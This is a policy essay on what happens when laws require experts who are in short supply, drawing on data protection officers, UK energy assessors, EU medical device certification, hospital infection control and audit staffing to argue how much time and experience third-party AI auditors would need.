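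On average, 16.9% of respondents said that nobody expected their DPO to make the reports to top management that the GDPR requires, and in four countries the figure was 30% or more. Where DPOs did report, the most common frequency was once or twice a year. A DPO who has to report through a head of department can't easily tell the board about problems in that department.

Some employers interfered directly. A median of 13.82% of respondents said that the DPO received instructions on how to carry out the tasks, which the GDPR forbids, and in eight countries more than 20% said so. Some respondents may have misunderstood the question and counted ordinary management of the DPO's other job. Few DPOs reported being dismissed or punished for doing their work. The highest rate was 4.35%, or three of 69 DPOs, at the EU's own institutions. Eighteen of those 69 did not answer the question about how much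 time they could give to the role, and their regulator wondered whether they feared the consequences of answering honestly.

### The case for a more favourable view

Despite this, the EDPB called the results encouraging. Its press release, *Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024), reported that most DPOs said they had the necessary skills, clear tasks and the means to do their job, but that too many did not. Ten authorities had a broadly positive impression of the organisations they contacted, while four judged awareness and compliance low or insufficient.

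Austria's data protection authority examined eleven banks and found no significant problems. It reported that the banks gave their DPOs enough money, involved them in decisions and took their reports seriously. These findings are weak evidence about Austrian employers in general, because banks are used to supervision and can afford specialists. But they show that the role can work as the law intends when an organisation has the money and is used to complying with rules.

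The survey's most encouraging finding is that DPOs often have real influence on their employers. Even among the DPOs, who were less positive than the organisations, 47.3% said that their employer followed their opinions very well, and another 37.8% chose "good". Most French DPOs also say that their employers follow their advice.

However, these answers cover only the advice DPOs had a chance to give. An organisation that consults its DPO on small matters but not on its largest project can truthfully claim to follow every opinion. About half of the DPOs said their organisation consulted them at least three-quarters of the time, so many could easily have missed something important. A median of only 34.59% said the organisation always recorded its reasons when it rejected its DPO's advice, so an outsider would find it hard to check how often advice was rejected.

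### Does a DPO improve compliance?

No study seems to have isolated a DPO's effect on data breaches, complaints or compliance, or established whether a better qualified DPO has a larger one. The review *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) reports that the data gathered to evaluate the GDPR tend to measure perceptions, while evidence on how individual organisations comply rarely reaches policymakers, which partly explains this gap. The EDPB's survey, for example, asked whether DPOs had the means to do the job but not what happened to people's data as a result.

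The nearest thing to a measure of DPOs' results is economic. CNIL's *What are the economic benefits of having a DPO for a company?* (2025) found that the role is often profitable, particularly for companies with a positive approach to GDPR compliance. But it drew on the 2024 survey of French DPOs, who were in effect assessing the value of their own jobs. The companies with a positive approach might also have done well with a less capable DPO, or with none.

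*We Are Not There Yet* (2023) reports, based on preliminary discussions with people in data protection, security and legal roles, that they often act as auditors and critics inside their organisations. Lawmakers hoped data protection officers would play this role, but the discussions don't show how often the criticism changes anything.

A simple comparison of organisations with and without a DPO would be misleading. Companies that must have a DPO tend to hold more data, or more sensitive data, and may well have more breaches. Well-qualified DPOs probably work for employers that also spend more on security. Breach counts are also a doubtful measure, because a good DPO may discover and report incidents that a poor one would miss, so an organisation's record could appear to worsen after it hires a good DPO.

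Germany's 20-person threshold could allow a fairer test, because researchers could compare companies just above it with those just below. They would need to inspect a sample from each group themselves rather than rely on what the companies report. If Germany abolishes the rule as planned, they could also follow the companies that dismiss their DPOs.

### Scarcity or reluctance

If the number of qualified DPOs in Europe doubled, employers could ask for more expertise, and external DPOs might have fewer clients each. But the increase would do little to fix failings that have little to do with a shortage of experts, such as a ministry telling its DPO about only one matter in twenty, or employers giving their DPO instructions or keeping the DPO away from the board.

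A shortage of qualified people best explains the low entry standards. Estonia's data protection authority noted that many DPOs started around the time the GDPR came into force, when competent people were probably harder to find and employers set lower requirements. It added that the country might still have few top specialists, because advanced training was lacking and expensive, so employers often gave the post to existing staff. In Croatia, the EDPB supported a training programme for the health and education sectors to address a shortage of experienced practitioners.

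Even without such a shortage, DPOs can lack the time or help they need, as the EU's own institutions show. These institutions have had to appoint DPOs since 2001, long before most European companies. Of the 69 DPOs who replied to a survey by the institutions' regulator, the European Data Protection Supervisor, 52 had at least six years' experience of data protection (EDPS, 2024). Yet almost half of the 69 said that their resources were insufficient, and fewer than 30% had their own budget.

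Estonia's authority suspected that some managers don't understand the workload, and that a DPO who asks for a colleague can't convince them alone. It suggested a questionnaire to show whether an organisation probably needed a second DPO, because managers might trust an outside opinion more. One large public body there already had two DPOs, and a ministry was hiring someone to help its DPO.

Scarcity and reluctance are hardest to tell apart when pay is involved. A shortage raises the salary a good DPO can command, and an employer who won't or can't match it will report that there are no suitable candidates. Public bodies with fixed pay scales may be especially prone to this, although the survey had no questions about salaries. Among the few respondents who admitted to having no DPO when the law required one, some said that theirs had quit and they couldn't find a replacement. We would need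 the advertised salary and the number of applicants to know whether there were no suitable candidates or the offer was too low.

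## What happened when legal deadlines came before there were enough assessors

An employer who couldn't find a qualified data protection officer could give the title to someone already on the staff. Some laws don't allow a substitute like this, because they forbid a sale or a contract until an outside assessor has given approval. The British government applied this kind of rule to house sales in 2007, the European Union to medical devices from 2021, and the US Defense Department to its contractors' cybersecurity from 2025. All three had to change their original plans.

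### Home energy assessors in England and Wales

The Housing Act 2004 required anyone selling a home in England and Wales to provide a Home Information Pack, a bundle of documents such as proof of ownership and local searches. Ministers wanted the pack to include a home condition report, a survey by a new kind of professional called a home inspector. In a 2003 statement in UK parliamentary records, the government promised not to require these reports until enough inspectors were trained.

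According to Solicitors Journal's *Close examination*, newcomers to home inspection needed about 12 months of intensive training as well as practical experience, and the official estimate of inspectors required was between 5,091 and 7,429. The Independent's *The HIP debate still rages, but the home inspectors march on* counted 196 fully qualified inspectors and just over 2,000 in training. In July 2006, less than a year before home information packs were due, the housing minister, Yvette Cooper, made the condition report voluntary. One reason was concern that the 7,000 inspectors needed would not be in place in time, according to Housebuilder's *Home information packs* (2006).

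That left the energy performance certificate, which rates a home's energy efficiency from A to G. An EU directive required it anyway, and a domestic energy assessor could produce one after a much shorter course. Banks (2008) noted in *Implementation of Energy Performance Certificates in the Domestic Sector* that some assessors may have had only a few weeks' training in home energy. The government had therefore reduced the shortage by requiring a simpler check. But the new qualification was approved only in February 2007, and the packs were due on June 1.

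On May 22, ten days before the deadline, the Communities Secretary, Ruth Kelly, told the House of Commons that 520 assessors had full accreditation. She said that 2,000 or more would be needed on June 1 and over 2,500 by the end of the month, according to her statement as reproduced in *Energy Performance Certificates and Home Information Packs* (2007).

The bottleneck was accreditation, the last step. Kelly counted 3,200 people who had passed the exams. Of these, 520 were accredited, 980 had applied and were waiting for a decision, and 1,700 had not applied. Another 2,500 people were still in training.

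Some of the delay was administrative. Building's *Qualified assessors are still waiting for approval* reported that some people had waited months for approval after their exams. Peter Housden, the department's most senior civil servant, told MPs that other assessors had chosen to put off paying for accreditation (Communities and Local Government Committee, *Minutes of Evidence*, 2007). He admitted that officials had relied on assurances from accrediting bodies and pack providers, and had learned of the problem too late. The department then began telephoning assessors to ask whether they were ready to work, but it would have been useful to do this in the spring.

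### The shortage and the lawsuit

Besides the shortage, the government faced a court challenge to the energy certificates from the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS). RICS objected to a lack of consultation and to rules stricter than the EU directive. The government wanted a certificate to be no more than three months old when a home went on the market, while the directive allowed up to ten years. In mid-May a judge issued an interim order that would have kept the certificates out of the packs until the court had considered the case. Kelly settled by temporarily raising the age limit to 12 months and promising a new consultation.

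Either the court order or the shortage of assessors would have been enough to prevent the planned start on June 1. The 520 assessors could not have served the whole market. Even with 5,000, the court order would have kept the certificates out, and Kelly thought it neither practical nor acceptable to introduce the packs without them. The department gave both reasons in a memorandum quoted in the Merits of Statutory Instruments Committee's *Twenty-Fourth Report*. But the settlement dealt with the court order at once, so the lawsuit can't explain why the department then introduced the packs in stages.

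MPs also blamed the department for the shortage. The Communities and Local Government Committee's *Second Report* called it "casuistry" for the department to cite a lack of inspectors, because it had caused the shortage by watering down the packs and repeatedly delaying them. The committee's chapter on the packs said candidates were understandably reluctant to spend their savings on training for jobs that the government would not guarantee. The Independent's *Sellers' packs*, reporting on the findings, noted that dropping the condition report had also cut what assessors could expect to earn. The MPs concluded that ministers had phased in the packs because they lost their nerve in the face of vocal opposition.

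The committee was probably right about the 2006 reversal, which gave anyone considering the job a good reason to hesitate. It was less fair about the May 22 postponement, because Kelly's officials had already counted the 520 by then. The late approval of the qualification also explains much of the shortage, since it left less than four months to recruit, train, examine and accredit 2,000 people.

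### How quickly supply caught up

The government replaced the single start date with three phases based on the size of the home. Baroness Andrews, a junior minister, set out the tests for moving from one phase to the next in a letter printed with the Lords committee's report. She expected to need 2,000 assessors and inspectors before including three-bedroom homes, and 3,000 before including the whole market. Every region also had to have enough of them, and ministers would consider how the earlier phases had gone.

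| Date | Accredited | Needed at that stage |
|---|---|---|
| May 22, 2007 | 520 | 2,000 for all homes on June 1 |
| Early August 2007 | about 2,300 | about 1,150 for homes with four or more bedrooms |
| November 15, 2007 | 5,794 | 3,000 for all homes |
| January 23, 2008 | 6,467 | 3,000 for all homes |

The August figures come from a pack provider, who said there were already twice as many assessors as the first phase needed (quoted in Vorster, 2007, *Too many Home Information Pack assessors and not enough houses*). The November count is from Andrews, in *Fifth Report*, and the January count is the department's own.

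Packs became compulsory for homes with four or more bedrooms on August 1, for three-bedroom homes on September 10 and for all others on December 14, according to the Communities and Local Government Committee's *Further information on Home Information Packs*. Housden told MPs on October 22 that there were probably more than enough assessors for every home on the market. A week later, Cooper told the committee that London, the last region to catch up, now had enough too. The shortage therefore lasted less than five months beyond the original deadline.

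The delay continued after the shortage of assessors had ended. Because the start date depended on ministers' judgement of conditions, they could find new reasons to wait. By October, Cooper was citing the quiet housing market and the uncertainty that followed the troubles of Northern Rock, a British bank. One MP pointed out that the EU directive still obliged the government to introduce energy certificates and that there was no longer a shortage to excuse the delay.

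In June, the environmental group Friends of the Earth had called it "perverse" to wait for assessors before naming the later dates, because trainees would hesitate to pay for accreditation without knowing when the work would come. It proposed a short delay with firm dates, and wanted the government to pay the accreditation fees of people who had already trained. Assessor numbers rose more than tenfold by November without these measures, so the uncertainty didn't stop people from qualifying. With firm dates, they might still have qualified sooner, and would have known how long they would have to live without income from the work.

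### What happened to people who had paid for training

People who had trained as home inspectors were the first to lose out when the home condition report became voluntary in 2006. Many threatened to sue for training costs of up to £10,000, according to Building's *Government shocks industry by rethinking home condition reports and planning gain supplement*.

Building's *Most energy performance certifiers inspect just over one home per day* reported that energy assessors had paid between £3,000 and £5,000 for training and were earning less than £10,000 a year from the work, though some training companies had promised £50,000 to £80,000. Pamela Duncanson, who ran a support group for assessors in the north-east of England, had paid about £4,000 to be ready for June and did not get a first job until October. At £45 a certificate, the top of the usual range, an assessor would need to issue 89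 certificates to recover that money, before expenses.

Banks estimated that an assessor could realistically complete three or four certificates a day. In January 2008, most areas had between 1 and 1.4 homes per assessor per working day. Coverage, the ratio of available to required expert time, had therefore risen from about a quarter in May 2007 to between two and four. Another 4,500 people were still qualifying.

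The delay only partly caused this. House sales were falling, and the Council of Mortgage Lenders expected them to drop by at least another 15% in 2008. The recruitment campaign had also brought in too many people. Paul Staley, whose company managed more than 100 assessors and laid off about a third of them, accused the department of using inflated salaries to attract people. Neil Kurz, who ran another provider, said training companies had told people the country needed 7,500 to 8,000 assessors when the government's figure was 2,500, and that officials had failed to correct them. The government didn't comment.

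An overshoot like this is likely whenever training takes months. Thousands of people hear about a shortage at once, and each decides to train without knowing how many others have done the same. It happened again with assessors for commercial buildings. Experts feared a serious shortage because fewer than 300 had qualified, but Building later reported that another 2,250 were in training or awaiting accreditation, which would give the industry more than six times as many assessors as it needed.

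The government found some work for assessors who had qualified early by inviting councils and housing associations to commission certificates voluntarily. Assessors had produced about 100,000 of these by late November 2007. This was a sensible use of idle assessors and gave them practice. A new government scrapped the packs in 2010 but kept the energy certificates, so the assessors kept their occupation.

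### Medical devices in the European Union

A company can't sell most medical devices in the European Union without a certificate from a notified body, usually a private firm that a national authority has designated to check devices. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR), adopted in 2017, made the checks stricter and required every notified body to apply for designation again. More than 50 had worked under the old rules. When the MDR took effect in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic, only about 20 had the new designation.

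The number of firms has since recovered. GÖG (2026), Austria's public health institute, received answers from all 53 notified bodies designated under the MDR, the related regulation on diagnostic tests, or both. The recovery took several years, compared with a few months for the British energy assessors. A notified body needs specialists in everything from heart valves to software, and authorities must examine the firm before it can start.

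Manufacturers had until May 2024 to replace their old certificates. In March 2023 the EU extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for the rest, if the manufacturer applied for a new certificate in time. Citeline's *Latest Numbers Show How MDR And IVDR Certificates Are Growing* reported in 2023 that notified bodies had long been under pressure to do more assessments than their resources allowed.

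Every manufacturer must apply, so the European Commission can count how many are waiting. GMP Compliance's *Survey of Notified Bodies on the Certification Procedure for Medical Devices* gives the figures for February 2025, and *EU MDR Notified Body Capacity Crisis 2026-2027* (Chen, 2026) gives those for October.

| Date | Applications so far | Certificates so far | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 28,489 | 12,177 | 16,312 |
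| October 2025 | 33,175 | 17,549 | 15,626 |

In those eight months the notified bodies issued 5,372 certificates and received 4,686 applications, so the backlog had just begun to shrink. If they kept issuing certificates at that rate, they would need about 23 months to clear it, even if nobody else applied. They would finish in September 2027, a few months before the first of the extended deadlines. The true backlog is somewhat smaller, because the difference between applications and certificates includes refused applications, of which there had been 650 by February.

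Notified bodies no longer seem to be issuing more certificates each year. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* reports that the cumulative total issued by members of Team-NB, the notified bodies' association, nearly doubled in 2024, from 5,727 to 11,292, but grew by only about 45% in 2025, to 16,453. These percentages exaggerate the slowdown, since the number issued per year fell only slightly, from 5,565 in 2024 to 5,161 in 2025. GMP Compliance's *Survey Results from Team Notified Body on the MDR and IVDR* gives a slightly higher total for the end of 2025, 17,260, but that wouldn't change the trend much.

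More assessors would only partly solve the problem, because manufacturers cause some of the delay that they blame on a lack of notified bodies. According to IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*, 60% of notified bodies took 13 to 18 months to certify a product together with the manufacturer's quality system. On average, the manufacturer had the file for 58% of that time and the notified body had it for 42%. Notified bodies most often refused applications because they were incomplete.

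In May 2026 the European Commission adopted a regulation on how notified bodies handle assessments. I3CGlobal's *EU MDR & IVDR Update* describes the regulation as an attempt to make them more consistent.

The queue does not include devices whose manufacturers gave up on certifying them. RAPS cites a study by the consultancy EY for the Commission, which found that more than half of the EU's device companies had reduced their product ranges to cope with the complexity of the new rules. Some of those products may have been outdated or unprofitable anyway, but patients who relied on them were still worse off. The extension protected patients from losing more devices at once, though it also let devices stay on sale for longer without passing the stricter checks. It also disadvantaged companies that had paid for an early certificate, because slower competitors could keep selling under their old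 ones.

### Cybersecurity certificates for defence contractors

The US Defense Department cut the number of outside assessments it would require before its deadline arrived. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) requires contractors to show that they protect sensitive government information. The first version, launched in 2020, would eventually have required outside assessments of nearly every company in the defence supply chain, around 300,000. In November 2021 the department suspended it and announced a version that lets most contractors assess themselves. In the final rule, published in October 2024, the department estimated that about 77,000 companies would still need a certificate from an outside assessment firm.

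A certificate lasts three years, so 77,000 companies would need about 25,700 assessments a year once the programme is fully in force. Fewer than 100 firms were authorised to do them in autumn 2025, so each would have to complete more than 250 a year, or about five a week.

The department is phasing in the duty on set dates. Phase one began on November 10, 2025, and relies mainly on self-assessment. Phase two is scheduled to begin on November 10, 2026, when outside certificates will become a normal condition of winning contracts that involve the more sensitive information. Further phases follow in November 2027 and November 2028. This schedule gives assessors the firm dates that Friends of the Earth wanted for British assessors, so they can judge when their training will lead to work.

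Fixed dates carry the opposite risk, since the duty grows whether or not there are enough assessors. If there aren't, contractors lose contracts, and small companies will probably find it hardest to get an early appointment. In phase two, however, the department may let a company win a contract without the certificate and require it only when the contract comes up for extension. Officials can therefore relax the duty one contract at a time without a public announcement, which would make a delay much harder to notice than the one Kelly had to explain to the Commons.

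### A visible queue or hidden thin work

When a law blocks a sale until an assessor approves it, a shortage of assessors is obvious. People selling a house or a heart valve have to wait, and they know exactly what the delay costs them. Officials can count the waiting applications, newspapers can publish the number, and the sellers have a strong reason to ask for a later deadline.

A duty to appoint someone doesn't create such a queue, because the employer can register a name by the deadline and carry on with business. If the new DPO has only two hours a week for the job, the employer saves money, the regulator still sees a full register, and the people whose data the organisation holds can't tell how little time the DPO has. The shortage wasn't preventing anyone from operating, so nobody cited it to lobby for postponing the appointments.

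The GDPR took effect on schedule partly because organisations could comply with it badly. The British packs and the MDR missed their deadlines because the law left less room for poor compliance. A postponed deadline therefore doesn't show that a mandate was worse prepared than one that started on time, and the same applies to the EU's decision to postpone the high-risk duties in its AI Act.

A visible shortage of assessors also helps people who never wanted the law. RICS said it supported energy certificates, but others opposed the packs altogether, and having only 520 assessors gave them a better argument than any complaint about red tape. Legislators who hear that there aren't enough assessors need to find out whether the shortage is temporary and whether the people reporting it would support the law if there were enough.

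Blocking a sale doesn't guarantee a careful check either. Once Britain had too many energy assessors, the price of a certificate fell from about £100 to as little as £40. Banks argued that assessors had to rush from one home to the next at that price and would inevitably make mistakes. Banks inferred this from prices and interviews and didn't re-inspect any homes, but the incentives were clear. "Nobody is interested in a quality product," one solicitor said. Sellers needed a certificate, and few cared whether it was a good one.

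The simplified check was also limited by its software, which was designed to leave assessors few decisions because many were inexperienced. An assessor who found condensation on the rafters, for example, was instructed to delete the advice to insulate the loft. A more experienced person could have recommended better ventilation first and insulation afterwards, but the system had no way to record that.

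Blocked sales exposed the shortage of assessors, but once the queue cleared, poor assessments were as hard to detect as poor work by DPOs. The government knew how many assessors each region had and how many days a certificate took. To check whether the certificates were right, it would have had to send a second assessor to some of the same homes.

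## What trained staff add, measured in hospitals and accounting

Little of the evidence on energy assessors and DPOs shows whether they did the job well. Hospitals and company accounts offer better evidence, because researchers can count patients who catch an infection during their stay and companies that have to correct their published figures. Both fields have also been short of trained specialists, so researchers could compare organisations that had enough with those that didn't.

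### How American hospitals filled a new post

In the 1960s, some US hospitals began appointing people to track infections patients caught on the wards and find ways to prevent them. In 1976, the body that accredits US hospitals, now called the Joint Commission, made an infection control programme a condition of accreditation.

Dixon recounts in *Control of Health-Care–Associated Infections, 1961–2011* that hospitals often gave the new posts to their own nurses and laboratory staff, few of whom had more than cursory training in epidemiology. Many of these early staff had taken a week-long course at the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, or had learned from someone who had. The doctors who supervised them often did so part time, and many were unpaid volunteers. Few of the new staff had experience investigating outbreaks, so when they found a problem they often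 applied a general guideline that seemed sensible instead of looking for the local cause.

Practitioners founded a professional society in 1972, but certification began only in 1980, four years after the accreditation rule. Nearly every US hospital had a programme by the early 1990s.

### The SENIC project

In the early 1970s the CDC set out to learn whether these programmes worked, in the Study on the Efficacy of Nosocomial Infection Control, or SENIC ("nosocomial" means caught in hospital). The 1976 rule probably came before the evidence for it, although Dixon credits SENIC's results with bringing the rule about. The researchers were still collecting records in 1976 and published their main results in 1985.

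Haley, Culver and colleagues (1985), in *The efficacy of infection surveillance and control programs in preventing nosocomial infections*, compared rates of urinary, surgical wound, lung and bloodstream infections in 1970 with those in 1975 and 1976. They used a random sample of 338 hospitals, about half of which had an established programme, and more than 339,000 patient records.

Programmes with all the essential components reduced infection rates by 32%. They actively tracked and controlled infections, had one infection control nurse for every 250 beds and a trained physician, and told surgeons how often their patients' wounds became infected. In hospitals without an effective programme, the infection rate rose by 18% over the same period. A hospital whose rate stayed level was therefore doing better than most, though it would have looked like a failure without that comparison.

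CDC's *Public Health Focus* (1992) reports that in the mid-1970s only 0.2% of US hospitals had programmes that worked against all four kinds of infection. Haley and colleagues estimated that hospitals were preventing 6% of the country's roughly two million hospital infections a year and could have prevented another 26%, or about 520,000.

The accreditation rule did not close the gap quickly. A second survey in 1983 found that hospitals had greatly increased their tracking and control work, but many still had too few nurses, no trained physician or no reports to surgeons. *Update from the SENIC project. Hospital infection control* (1985) reports that the share of hospitals giving surgeons their own infection rates had fallen from 19% to 13%. Seven years after the rule, hospitals were preventing about 9% of infections but could have prevented 32%. An inspector who checked only whether each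 hospital had a programme would have missed most of these shortcomings.

Hospitals in SENIC chose their own programmes rather than being assigned them, so those that employed a trained physician may have been better run in other ways. The researchers adjusted for other hospital and patient characteristics, and the comparison with 1970 helps account for advantages a hospital already had. Because the components worked as a package, and the mix needed varied by type of infection, the 32% doesn't measure the separate contributions of the nurses and the physician's training.

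Another problem was that staff who look for infections may also note more of them in patient records. The SENIC team investigated this in one hospital, in *Effect of an infection surveillance and control program on the accuracy of retrospective chart review*. More thorough notes would have made hospitals with programmes appear to have more infections, so they could only have made the programmes' benefit look smaller than it was.

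The full programme was also cheap. The CDC estimated that it cost $60,000 per 250 beds in 1985 dollars, or $243 million for the whole country, while hospital infections cost about $4 billion. A programme would pay for itself by preventing 6% of infections. Preventing 32% would have saved about five times the programme's cost.

### What became of the 250-bed ratio

One infection control nurse per 250 beds became the usual benchmark, but hospitals came to need more. Healthcare Facilities Today's *Infection Preventionist Staffing Levels Correlate to HAI Incidence* gives current ratios of one infection specialist per 69 to 100 beds. The Association for Professionals in Infection Control and Epidemiology (APIC) now considers any single ratio outdated and has built a staffing calculator that accounts for what a hospital does, such as whether it has a burn unit or performs stem cell transplants.

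In 2024 APIC tried the calculator on 390 hospitals. The median hospital had one full-time specialist per 121 beds, according to *Novel Calculator Aids Infection Prevention and Control Staffing* (2024). That is about twice the staffing SENIC recommended, yet the calculator rated 79.2% of the hospitals understaffed. APIC's *Hospitals that are Understaffed for Infection Prevention and Control Have Higher Rates* (2024) reports that 25% of the understaffed hospitals had high rates of urinary infections from catheters, compared with 7% of the other hospitals. For wound infections after colon surgery, the figures were 25.6% and 14.6%, according to Healio's *Inadequate staffing linked to higher rates of hospital infections* (2024).

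APIC's president went too far in saying the study "lays to rest any doubt" about the need for adequate staffing. The study looked at hospitals at one point in time, so it can't separate the effect of staffing from the effects of money or good management. Only about 80 hospitals had enough staff by the calculator's standard, so 7% of them is five or six hospitals. APIC also notes that more than 85% of respondents who felt short of staff worked at hospitals the calculator rated as understaffed. But the calculator rated 79% of all hospitals as understaffed, so the agreement is little better than chance. APIC represents the people hospitals would hire if they followed its advice. SENIC is much better evidence that staffing matters, and the newer study is mainly useful as a sign of how much the work has grown since the 1970s.

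### Accounting errors when staff are scarce

A company's own accountants prepare its accounts and run its internal controls, such as the rule that no one may both approve and record a payment. Outside auditors then check the results. If someone later finds a serious error in the accounts, the company has to issue a corrected version, called a restatement.

Hospitals and accounting firms are both short of trained staff. American audit inspectors have found more deficient audits since 2020. CFO Brew's *Is the accounting shortage behind the drop in audit quality?* (2024) reports that the US audit regulator interviewed 15 practice leaders and 141 partners at six large firms, and found that the accountant shortage and remote work were possible causes. Interviews can't separate the effects of the two, but several studies have measured the effect of staffing more directly.

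*The Price of an Accountant Shortage* (Hann, Yang and Zheng, 2023), a preliminary draft, uses the time a company takes to fill an accounting vacancy as a sign of shortage. Across 2,928 listed US companies, the average time rose from 43 to 56 days between 2008 and 2022. When a company took about 25 days longer than average, it was 8% to 10% more likely to disclose a serious control weakness the following year, and 4.5% to 6.8% more likely to file its accounts late. These are relative increases. Serious control weaknesses appeared in 8.5% of cases overall, so the longer search would raise the risk to a little over 9%.

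A badly run company might both put off applicants and have poor controls, so Hann and colleagues compared each company with itself in other years. They also found that slow hiring was not correlated with control weaknesses from before the vacancy, and that slow hiring of IT staff was not correlated with control weaknesses at all. An event they didn't measure could still have caused both slow hiring and weak controls in the same year. The true effect could also be larger than their estimate, because they could count only the weaknesses that somebody found, and a short-staffed company may overlook more of its own.

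In *Auditor distraction*, Ege, Kim and Wang (2024) counted job advertisements aimed at people with auditing experience in American cities from January to March each year, when outside auditors are busiest. A large rise in advertisements, of one standard deviation, made a restatement 3.6% to 4.3% more likely, according to George Mason University (2024), where Kim teaches. The effect was stronger in overworked offices and weaker among auditors who had just had a bigger raise than usual. It was also stronger when the jobs were at companies without publicly traded shares, which makes it less likely that listed companies in trouble were simply hiring more accountants and correcting more accounts at once. A local boom could still have contributed.

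The largest estimate comes from China, where the four biggest international audit firms (the Big 4) opened offices in one city after another. In *Brain Drain or Brain Gain?*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied the clients of other audit firms in 23 of these cities during the three years before and after the first Big 4 office opened.

| Share of yearly accounts later restated | Before | After |
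|---|---|---|
| Cities where a Big 4 firm opened an office | 11.4% | 14.5% |
| Cities with no Big 4 office | 15.6% | 13.6% |

Restatements rose by 3.1 percentage points in the first group and fell by 2 points in the second, a difference of 5.1 points. After adjusting for features of the companies and cities, Huang and colleagues estimated the effect at 3.9 points, or about 29% of the average rate.

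After the Big 4 came, the local firms recruited fewer newly arrived accountants, lowered the entry requirements in their job advertisements and offered more benefits. The shortage therefore raised pay while lowering standards. Competition for clients probably doesn't explain the rise in restatements, because only 11 clients moved to a Big 4 firm. But the Big 4 chose which cities to enter, and those cities started with unusually few restatements, so part of the rise could be a return to normal. This is less of a worry because Huang and colleagues checked that the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand.

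A shortage of qualified people does not always lower quality. *A New Wave of Talent* (Bianchi, Liao and colleagues, 2026) found that when China required the Big 4 accounting firms to have more locally qualified partners, the firms mostly promoted existing employees and kept audit quality steady overall. These large firms could do this because they had trained people ready for promotion, which a new profession doesn't have.

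### Whose hours matter

South Korea requires audit firms to publish how many hours each rank of auditor spends on each client. Heo, Kwon and Tan, in *Auditors' Responses to Workload Imbalance and the Impact on Audit Quality*, analysed these figures for 1,016 audits of the 2014 financial year. In the busy season, senior auditors (those below partner with more than three years' experience) spent fewer hours on each audit, and misstatements were more common.

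Quality suffered less when senior and junior auditors, who do most of the work at the client's offices, did a larger share of the hours. A larger share for partners didn't have this effect. A partner who reviews a file can't easily make up for evidence that nobody collected. Doing some of the work earlier in the year also helped, but firms did no more of this for busy-season clients than for others. The study covers one year, and companies audited in the busy season may differ from the rest, so its findings on hours are only suggestive.

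*Disentangling Reputation from Effort* (2026), a later Korean study, similarly reports that clients of the Big 4 restate their accounts less often, but that this advantage weakens once the audit team's hours are taken into account. A well-known auditor is therefore partly a sign that the audit team worked more hours. In February 2026, South Korea's financial regulator announced a plan to give priority in its inspections to companies whose auditors spent fewer hours (The Asia Business Daily, *Companies with Shorter Audit Input Hours to Be Prioritized for Inspection and Review*).

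Experience matters as well as time, so an audit office can get worse even if it replaces everyone who leaves. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Personnel Turnover, Auditor Labor Market, and Audit Quality*, used online résumés to track 200,708 American auditors. They found more misstatements among clients of offices with high turnover, especially when experienced and skilled people left. The same seems to hold for companies' own accountants. Richter (2026), in *Accounting staff turnover may lead to future financial reporting problems*, describes a study of more than 1,600 companies in which replacing accounting staff predicted later misstatements and late filings, most strongly where qualified accountants were hard to recruit.

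Requiring more education does not necessarily improve quality. American states raised the requirement for a public accountant's licence to 150 hours of college credit, about 30 more than a normal degree. Barrios found no difference in quality between accountants who qualified under this rule and the rest, and concluded that such requirements restrict entry while doing little to improve quality. The extra credits are general education, whereas the physician in an effective SENIC programme had training in infection control. Abramova's *Labor Supply and M&A in the Audit Market* reports that the reduced supply of accountants also led audit firms to merge and left the market more concentrated.

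### What can carry over to AI

Hospitals and accounting have little in common, but in both, results depended on how much time qualified people had for each site and whether they had practised that kind of work. There is no obvious reason AI should be different. An evaluator with three days to test a model will try fewer things than one with three weeks, and a good general engineer may never have tested a frontier model. A regulator could therefore ask AI auditors for the hours each rank worked, which Korean audit firms already publish, and for each person's experience with similar models.

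The sizes of these effects don't carry over to AI oversight. SENIC could compare 338 hospitals, while only a handful of companies build frontier models. Infections are also common enough to count, but the disasters AI evaluators are meant to prevent are rare, so a year without one is almost no evidence of how well the evaluators work. Counts of smaller incidents, like counts of data breaches, can rise when checking improves. Counts of restatements have the same flaw, but SENIC largely avoided it by searching patient records for infections instead of relying on hospitals' own reports.

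The nearest substitute in AI would be to plant known flaws in a model, give it to teams with different amounts of time and experience, and count how many flaws each team finds. This would measure only how well teams find the kinds of flaw that somebody thought to plant, but it could give lawmakers a rough idea of how many hours a proper check takes. They would need to repeat the test often, because AI models change far faster than hospitals, and even the 250-bed ratio went out of date.

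## How an audit becomes a checklist

An audit team without enough time or experience still has to hand in a report. The team may make more mistakes, as the accounting studies found, but it can also complete every step correctly and learn almost nothing about whether the organisation is doing what the law intended. Critics call this box-ticking, meaning checks that satisfy the wording of a duty without showing whether the duty serves its purpose.

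### From judgement to paperwork

Suppose a law requires AI companies to have an adequate process for handling safety incidents. An experienced auditor might pick a past incident and trace who noticed it, whom they told, how long it took to reach someone with the authority to act, and whether anything changed afterwards. The auditor bases each question on the previous answer. This takes days, and few people can do it well.

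An audit firm with too few qualified evaluators for its clients will ask them to write a form for junior staff. Beginners can't learn from a form what ought to seem odd, so the evaluators write questions with definite answers, such as whether the company has a written incident plan, whether a senior manager has signed it, and whether anyone has reviewed it in the past year. A beginner can answer these in an afternoon.

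The form also changes what counts as evidence. The easiest proof that a plan exists is the plan itself, so inexperienced auditors collect documents. Companies soon learn which documents auditors want, and preparing them is cheaper than handling incidents better.

The audit then produces a complete file instead of a finding. The partner who signs the report checks that every question has an answer, and the regulator checks that there is a report. Everyone involved may have acted honestly and sensibly, but nobody knows how the company would respond if something went wrong outside working hours.

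Forms stop people from forgetting things and let a few experts guide many beginners, which is why the software for British energy assessors left so little to their discretion. Forms do harm when they also determine what the auditor looks at.

Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that many audits are rituals. They reassure the public by checking an organisation's systems of control, but largely ignore the work those systems are supposed to control. *Informing Possible Futures for the use of Third-Party Audits in AI Regulations* (Faveri and Auld, 2023) borrows Power's definition of an audit, which includes "a clearly defined object", and uses the Rana Plaza factory site in Bangladesh to show how much depends on that object. TÜV India audited the site against a code of conduct for suppliers. The building collapsed in 2013 and killed 1,134 workers.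 The code didn't cover structural safety, so even a far more skilled auditor could have followed it without inspecting the building's structure.

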